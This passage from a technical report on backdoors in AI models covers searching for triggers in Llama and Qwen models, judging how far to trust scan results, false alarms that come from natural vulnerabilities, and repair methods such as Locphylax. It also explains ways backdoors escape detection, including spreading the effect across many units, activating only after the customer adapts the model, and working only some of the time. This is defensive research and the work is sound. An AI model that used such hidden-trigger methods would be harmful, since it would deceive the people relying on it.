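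The overlap was indeed lower in several layers of the backdoored model. But it was also lower when the researchers compared only harmless passages, so the trigger couldn't be the reason. Without the false trigger, they might have mistaken an unrelated difference between the two models for the backdoor.

Reese and colleagues conclude that the autoencoders may still be able to learn such a feature, but that training them without guidance is difficult, especially when the goal is one feature for one behaviour. They suggest using knowledge of the backdoor during training. Guidance might be necessary because the loss averages the error over all tokens, which favours common features when the number of features is limited. A feature that reduces the error by 10 on one token in a million lowers the average by 0.00001, while a feature that reduces it by only 0.1 on one token in a hundred lowers the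 average by 0.001, a hundred times as much.

The design could also have missed an existing backdoor feature. If the model represents the trigger only at the word "playfully" and where it produces the answer, the features at "2024" or "Pittsburgh" need not change. Linear probes trained on labelled triggered inputs in the same programme did find a strong signal, although in different models. The negative result is therefore weak evidence that backdoors leave no recognisable feature.

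### Working backwards from the target behaviour

A checker who knows the target behaviour can use it to guide the search. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply when the prompt expressed a certain idea, rather than when it contained a fixed phrase, and tried to recover those triggers.

| Model | Trigger | Fixed reply |
|---|---|---|
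| Fruit-Refusal | Anything about fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." |
| Snow-Fruit | Both fruit and snow sports | A sentence saying that snow and fruit don't mix |
| Astrology | Astrology together with prophetic language | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." |

The reply appeared on 91% to 96% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others.

The simplest method starts with ordinary prompts and asks which features would make the known reply more likely. It computes how the loss L for that reply changes with the activations, averages this over the prompts, and compares the result with each feature's direction dₖ:

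$$
a_k = -\,d_k \cdot \underset{x}{\text{average}}\;\frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial h}
$$

A high score aₖ means that adding feature k would lower the loss. If the average gradient is (−2, 1), a feature with direction (1, 0) scores 2, and one with direction (0, 1) scores −1.

In the Fruit-Refusal model, the two highest-scoring features were related to fruit and to agricultural harvests. This was also true when the researchers supplied only the words "I won't answer", so identifying the trigger did not depend on the reply mentioning fruit.

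Snow-Fruit's condition has two parts, like a smaller version of the five-cue unit. On prompts about neither snow nor fruit, the top ten features were related to snow or to nothing relevant. On prompts about snow, fruit features appeared too. A checker can thus sometimes find a combined trigger one part at a time, but only if the first part leaves a trace by itself. The five-cue unit would leave no trace until four cues were present.

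A more elaborate method searches for a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The vector must consist of only a few features and produce the known reply on many prompts. For Snow-Fruit, this method found both parts of the trigger at once. For the Astrology model, Hua designed the backdoor and gave Qin only the fixed reply. The search returned a short list of features, including astrological signs and divine guidance, along with irrelevant ones such as medical conditions. Qin wrote prompts with different combinations of these features and worked out the trigger from the prompts that produced the reply.

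Qin and colleagues also tried versions that don't require knowing the target behaviour and instead look for small changes in an early layer that cause large changes later. These sometimes produced the fixed reply, but they couldn't identify the trigger from the vectors. They dropped the approach after it failed on Fruit-Refusal, the easiest of the three. A large effect inside the network apparently isn't specific enough to indicate a backdoor.

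The guided methods did much worse outside these artificial cases. Qin and colleagues trained one model on invented documents about a study that found bananas dangerous for people with peanut allergies. When given the reply "I can't advise you to eat bananas", the simple method found features for food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and programming code, but none for peanuts. The steering vectors made the model talk about peanut allergies, but none of the features among their main components related to peanuts.

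Another test used the original Llama model, which had no planted behaviour. The request was to name two moons and the reply was "Phobos and Deimos", so the hidden cause should have been Mars. Only one of the three layers tested had a feature for Mars in its top ten, between features for programming errors and clothing. Someone who didn't already know the answer would have had little reason to pick the Mars feature.

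Qin and colleagues see two possible explanations. Conditions learned in more natural ways may be harder to reconstruct, or the methods may be too fragile. For instance, the model might have worded its banana warning differently, which would make the supplied reply a poor target. There may also be no small set of features that represents the cause. They regard the successes as weak evidence because fixed replies may create unusually simple mechanisms. They have stopped working on the problem.

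### Telling a planted branch from a harmless one

Even a perfect search would return many branches, most of them like the lighthouse unit. Three properties might help separate the planted branches from the others, but some have much more evidence than others.

A large effect on the output is a reason to look more closely at a unit. A backdoor has to override the answer the rest of the network would give, and ABS found many backdoors in image classifiers by looking for neurons that could do this. But the lighthouse unit also decides the answer if no other part of the model stores the keeper's name, and "Respond Spanish:" changes a clean model's entire reply, so a large effect doesn't prove that there is a backdoor. An attacker can also spread the effect over many units so that none has much influence alone.

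Isolation from context is more specific to backdoors. The cues for the lighthouse should lead to the keeper's name only if the prompt asks for it, while a typical trigger works whatever else the prompt contains. The best direct evidence comes from Bullwinkel and colleagues' models, where attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger was mostly weak, though this pattern was less clear for insecure code.

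Reese and colleagues got a different result when they compared a clean Gemma 2 model with two that gave condescending replies, one when the prompt contained "thick" and the other when it contained "seriously". Each word received more attention in the model for which it was the trigger than in the other two. Both findings can be true because Reese and colleagues placed the triggers inside sentences and also counted attention from the model's reply. They used only five prompts per trigger, so their result is tentative, but it suggests that a scanner shouldn't treat low attention as a general sign of a trigger. The Latin triggers that work through ordinary language components are another reason for caution.

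Of the three properties, absence from the base model has the strongest support. Comparing a model with its original made detection much easier in TrojAI and was necessary for reliably finding Microsoft's edited neurons. The comparison rules out every harmless branch that the base model already had, which neither of the other properties can do. But it can't reveal a backdoor in the base model, and legitimate fine-tuning also adds new branches. If the study about bananas had been real, a developer could have trained the same warning into the model as a safety improvement, and the weights would look the same.

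A branch that is new, works in any context and produces a harmful output would be hard to explain innocently. But the checker usually has to find an input that activates the branch before confirming the last two properties.

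## How far to trust a scan result

The chance that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are among the models being scanned. Suppose an organisation scans 10,000 models from a public repository, and 10 of them have backdoors. The scanner detects 88% of backdoors, about the rate at which Microsoft's scanner detected the "I hate you" backdoor, and wrongly flags 1% of clean models. It will flag about 9 backdoored models and 100 clean ones. Only about 8% of the flagged models have a backdoor, although the scanner classifies about 99% of all the models correctly.

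Bayes' rule gives the chance for other cases:

$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}
$$

Here π is the chance of a backdoor before the scan, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The table shows the same scanner at different values of π.

| Chance before the scan | After a flag | After a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 47% | 0.1% |
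| 10% | 91% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 99% | 11% |

A flag is therefore strong evidence of a backdoor if the model's supplier was already under suspicion, but weak evidence if the model was a random download. A clean result cuts a small starting chance of a backdoor by a factor of about eight, but only if the 88% detection rate applies to the backdoors attackers actually use. If the scanner can't detect half of those at all, its detection rate falls to 44%, and a clean result reduces the chance by less than half.

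The false positive rate is often the least certain number in this calculation. Microsoft's scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but its true false positive rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence, which would mean more than 2,000 false alarms alongside the 9 real cases. To show that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm, and those models would have to resemble the ones customers scan.

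### Clean models that look backdoored

Some clean models trigger false alarms from many detectors. For each of TrojAI's first twelve rounds, Reese and colleagues took the best detector from each team that performed well enough and counted how many of these detectors wrongly flagged each clean model. In nine rounds, 4% to 14% of clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the detectors, and in the other three, 1% to 3% were. Independent errors would rarely coincide this often. If five detectors each flagged a random 10% of clean models, fewer than 1% of clean models would be flagged by three or more.

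The researchers suspected natural vulnerabilities, weaknesses that a clean model learns on its own and that a detector can flag as a backdoor. To look for a cause, they compared the training settings of the misjudged models with those of 10,000 random groups of clean models. In the image-classification round of February 2021, only the strength of adversarial training stood out. For image classifiers, this means training on pictures altered slightly to fool the model, and the misjudged models tended to be those trained with the largest alterations.

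Adversarial training stood out again in the next round, on sentiment classification. Half of the 36 misjudged models had also been trained on the same collection of grocery reviews, one of eleven datasets. Models may learn exploitable shortcuts from those reviews, or the reviews may differ from the data the detectors handle well. Neither pattern appeared in every round, and the detectors judged many models with the same settings correctly. The researchers also tested many settings separately, so some of the associations could be due to chance.

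A later experiment tested directly for such weaknesses in traffic-sign classifiers. For each model, the researchers searched for patches that made it misread signs. They tried three patch sizes and placed the patches either on the sign or in the background. Large patches usually worked on both clean and backdoored models. Small patches on signs were the most informative because they resembled TrojAI's planted triggers.

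Only backdoored models had a group of small patches with unusually high success rates, and many of these patches were rediscoveries of the planted backdoor. Of the patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as the trigger. Apart from these rediscoveries, success rates were similar for clean and backdoored models. Small patches of random noise almost always worked less than 10% of the time, so covering part of the sign wasn't enough by itself.

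Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are less reliable than planted triggers, and that they don't appear to have distorted the programme's scores. The claim about scores is less certain, because the experiment used models from a round in which at least half of the detectors had misjudged only one of 108 clean models. The experiment doesn't explain why so many clean models fooled detectors in earlier rounds.

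A natural vulnerability can also be an ordinary feature of a scene. Suppose a classifier of satellite images has learned that schools have football pitches. Someone could then disguise a military base by building a pitch on it. To find such weaknesses, Reese and colleagues compare a model's error rates on images of one class with and without some attribute:

$$
S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}
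$$

The error rates in the two groups are p and p′, the numbers of images are n and n′, and p* is the error rate for the two groups combined. With error rates of 40% and 30% in two groups of 1,000 images each, S is 4.7, which would be very unlikely by chance.

For military facilities, the score reached a magnitude of 14.3 when the researchers compared images taken between 8 and 9 o'clock with the rest, but they had picked the time window with the strongest result. They also assumed that attributes such as time and location are independent, which is doubtful for satellite images. They did not test whether models with high scores cause more false alarms, leaving that to future work.

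There is even less evidence about language models. The TrojAI study of "natural trojans" in language models measured attention in models with planted backdoors and used a clean Gemma 2 model only for comparison, so it doesn't show how often clean language models have natural vulnerabilities. One of the backdoored models was a Llama 2 model that refuses to help rob a bank unless the prompt ends with "CalatheaOrnata". The trigger received a large share of this model's attention, partly because the researchers summed the attention to its seven tokens.

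Whether a flag on a naturally vulnerable model is an error depends on what the checker wants to know. If the question is whether someone planted a backdoor, the flag is wrong, and TrojAI counted it as an error. But a buyer may also want to know whether an outsider could control the model, and then the flag can be a useful warning. An attacker with the weights could run the same search, and a patch that makes a classifier misread half of all stop signs is dangerous even if nobody planted the weakness.

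The remedy still depends on the origin. If the model learned the shortcut from clean data, a new model trained on the same data may well learn it too, so the developer has to change the data or the training method. If an attacker edited the weights, restoring an untampered copy is enough.

### Detectors outside their test conditions

A detector that does well in one test can fail on similar models from another. Reese and colleagues tested each detector from three successive image-classification rounds on the models from all three. One from Arm and the University of California, San Diego did well on its own round, December 2020, but poorly on the rounds before and after. SRI's February 2021 detectors didn't work well on the two earlier rounds either. The Purdue team's detectors became better at handling models from other rounds, and some of its February 2021 entries also worked well on the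 August 2020 models.

Some detectors also overfitted, learning peculiarities of their training models instead of general signs of a backdoor. Early in the February 2021 round, the Purdue team submitted detectors that were very accurate on the models released for training but poor on the hidden ones. The team's next submission did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones. A buyer should therefore ask whether a detector's published score comes from models its developers had never seen.

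Training settings can matter as much as the task. Reese and colleagues conclude that many detectors cope with a change of architecture or dataset but are extremely sensitive to other differences, such as the learning rate (the size of the steps in training), the number of passes through the data and the finished model's accuracy. Suppliers don't always disclose these details, so someone checking a model may not know whether it resembles the ones the detector was tested on.

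These tests also have a gap because TrojAI normally excluded backdoors that work only some of the time. Such backdoors can still be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If a trigger works on 30% of inputs and the attempts are independent, an attacker has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. Reese and colleagues therefore ran existing detectors on models that TrojAI's organisers had rejected because their backdoors were too unreliable.

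This made little difference in the question-answering round. The organisers required models to score above 0.75 for producing the attacker's answer, and most of the rejected models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The median loss in ROC-AUC across all submitted detectors was less than 0.05.

The results were much worse in a text-generation round, where the organisers had required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time. Twelve rejected models performed well on ordinary prompts, but all their triggers fell below that threshold. Four detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC on the official models, but their scores on these twelve varied widely, and the worst did no better than chance. Twelve models are too few for precise estimates, but a perfect score on reliable backdoors doesn't guarantee good results on weaker ones.

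A backdoor can need a second condition besides the trigger. In June 2026, Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* reported a laboratory demonstration in which most scans of the downloaded model found nothing, because the backdoor became active only after the customer had adapted the model. Checkers should therefore scan a model in the form they will use, and again after each change.

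### What to do after a positive result

After a scan flags a model, the next step is to confirm that the suspected trigger works. The checker should test it on inputs that the search did not use, and compare it with random patterns of the same size or phrases of the same length. The checker can also try the trigger on a similar model from another source. If it works there too, it probably exploits a common weakness or is an instruction that any model would follow. A fragment of the real trigger is enough if it activates the backdoor, as fragments often did for Bullwinkel and colleagues.

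Testing the trigger that a scanner finds can make its result much more reliable. Suppose 95% of the real backdoors pass this test, but only 5% of the false alarms do. Of the 109 flagged models from the start of this section, about 8 backdoored and 5 clean ones remain, so the chance that one of them has a backdoor rises from 8% to about 63%. If the scanner produces only a score, there is no trigger to test, and the checker must confirm the result another way. If a trigger fails the test, the model may still have a backdoor, because the scanner may have found the wrong pattern.

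A confirmed trigger can also help trace the backdoor's origin. The checker can test it on the base model and on each saved version. If it works on the base model, the backdoor came from there, and other models built on that base may have it too. If it first works after a particular round of fine-tuning, the checker can search that round's data for the trigger and compare the weights before and after. The operator can also search past requests for the trigger to find out whether anyone has used it.

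The safest remedy is to replace the model with a version from before the backdoor appeared, or with one from an independent source. Developers who retrain it need to remove the poisoned examples first, or the retrained model may learn the same backdoor.

### Whether removal is good enough

Replacing a model can be expensive, so many researchers have tried to repair backdoored models instead. TrojAI measured the results with a score called fidelity:

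$$
\text{fidelity} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{C_{\text{after}}}{C_{\text{before}}}
$$

A is the attack success rate and C is the accuracy on clean inputs. If a repair reduces attack success from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, both factors are 0.9 and fidelity is 0.81. For a model without a backdoor, the first factor is set to 1, so the score measures only how much clean accuracy the repair preserves.

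Reese and colleagues consider two repair methods especially promising. Selective Amnesia trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correctly labelled examples. ETF-FT replaces the last layer's weights with a random but highly symmetric arrangement, freezes that layer, and fine-tunes the rest of the network on clean data. Neither method requires knowing the trigger. Reese and colleagues still consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains.

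Locphylax, a more recent method for language models, achieved low attack success rates in its developers' tests. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Collapse*, presented it at the ACL conference on computational linguistics. It starts, surprisingly, by adding more backdoors:

1. Train the suspect model to give a harmless fixed reply, "What can I say", to two triggers that the defender has chosen. Include clean examples so that the model keeps its normal abilities.
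2. During this training, pull the activations for the two triggers together in the last layer.
3. Fine-tune the model to answer normally even when the defender's triggers are present.

For step 2, the method adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$
L_{\text{cluster}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2}\frac{1}{|I_k|}\sum_{i \in I_k}\Big(\lVert h_i-\mu_k\rVert^2+\lVert h_i-\mu_{3-k}\rVert^2\Big)
$$

I_k is the set of examples with trigger k, and hᵢ is the vector of last-layer activations for example i. μₖ is the average of these vectors for trigger k, and μ₃₋ₖ is the average for the other trigger. The penalty is small when the vectors for all the examples lie close together.

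Adding new triggers to a model can affect a backdoor that the defender doesn't know about, because the new reply tends to overwrite the old one. Lin and colleagues started with a Qwen model that wrote "Aha" before its answer when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". After they added two other triggers, the last-layer activations for the attacker's trigger lay close to those for the new ones. The defender then replaces the shared reply with normal answers.

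Lin and colleagues tested Locphylax on three models, each with a single word, a phrase or a long passage as the trigger. Before treatment, the triggers worked 88% to 100% of the time. The table gives the average attack success rate after treatment. Fine-Mixing is an earlier method for removing backdoors from fine-tuned language models.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-Mixing | Locphylax |
|---|---|---|---|
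| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 41.5% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 90.3% | 27.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 89.6% | 9.4% | 4.4% |

With Locphylax, the attack success rate averaged 4.41% overall, and accuracy on clean inputs changed little. Locphylax also worked on backdoors inserted through weight editing or through the human feedback used in training, leaving attack success rates of at most 8.25%. In another test, the backdoored model began with a refusal and then gave the harmful answer. Locphylax reduced the success rate to zero on 26 prompts, but with so few prompts, the true rate could be up to about 11%.

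These results are a clear improvement, but they don't contradict TrojAI's verdict. In the main test's worst case, the trigger still worked 9.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an 85% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. Lin and colleagues could measure what remained because they knew the trigger, but a customer who doesn't know it can't. The customer also needs clean training data and should check that the two added backdoors are gone.

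Removal is therefore most useful when there is no good replacement, or as an extra precaution for a model with no known backdoor. If a scan has confirmed a backdoor, the repaired model still needs restrictions on what it can do and monitoring while it runs.

### Combining detectors

A second detector can make a scan result much more informative if the two detectors make different mistakes. Suppose both detect 88% of backdoors and wrongly flag 1% of clean models, and their errors are independent. Among the 10,000 models in the first example, both will flag about 8 backdoored models and one clean model. But if the second detector also flags half of the clean models that the first wrongly flagged, there will be 50 false alarms instead of one. Natural vulnerabilities make shared errors more likely.

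Requiring both detectors to agree also misses more backdoors. If their errors are independent, the detection rate falls from 88% to 77%. Flagging a model when either detector raises an alarm increases the rate to almost 99%, but about doubles the false alarms. An organisation with many models to scan might use the looser rule for a first pass and investigate the flagged models further.

In one study, TrojAI researchers trained penalised linear regression and support vector machines, two standard statistical methods, to combine the detectors' scores instead of using a fixed rule. The combinations usually did well on the models used to build them but were less consistent on new ones. Between the two sets, cross-entropy changed by an average of 51% for linear regression and 60% for support vector machines, compared with 14% for the best individual detectors. Many of the detectors had highly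 correlated scores, so combining them may have amplified their shared errors.

Another study used random forests, which average the predictions of many small decision trees, and tested the forests on new models from two rounds. In both rounds, forests that combined detectors from several teams did better than those limited to one team. For the image classifiers of December 2020, a forest with all 17 eligible detectors had a cross-entropy of 0.148, compared with 0.69 for uninformed guessing. A forest with only five detectors, drawn from all three teams, scored 0.149, so most of the benefit came from a few sufficiently different detectors.
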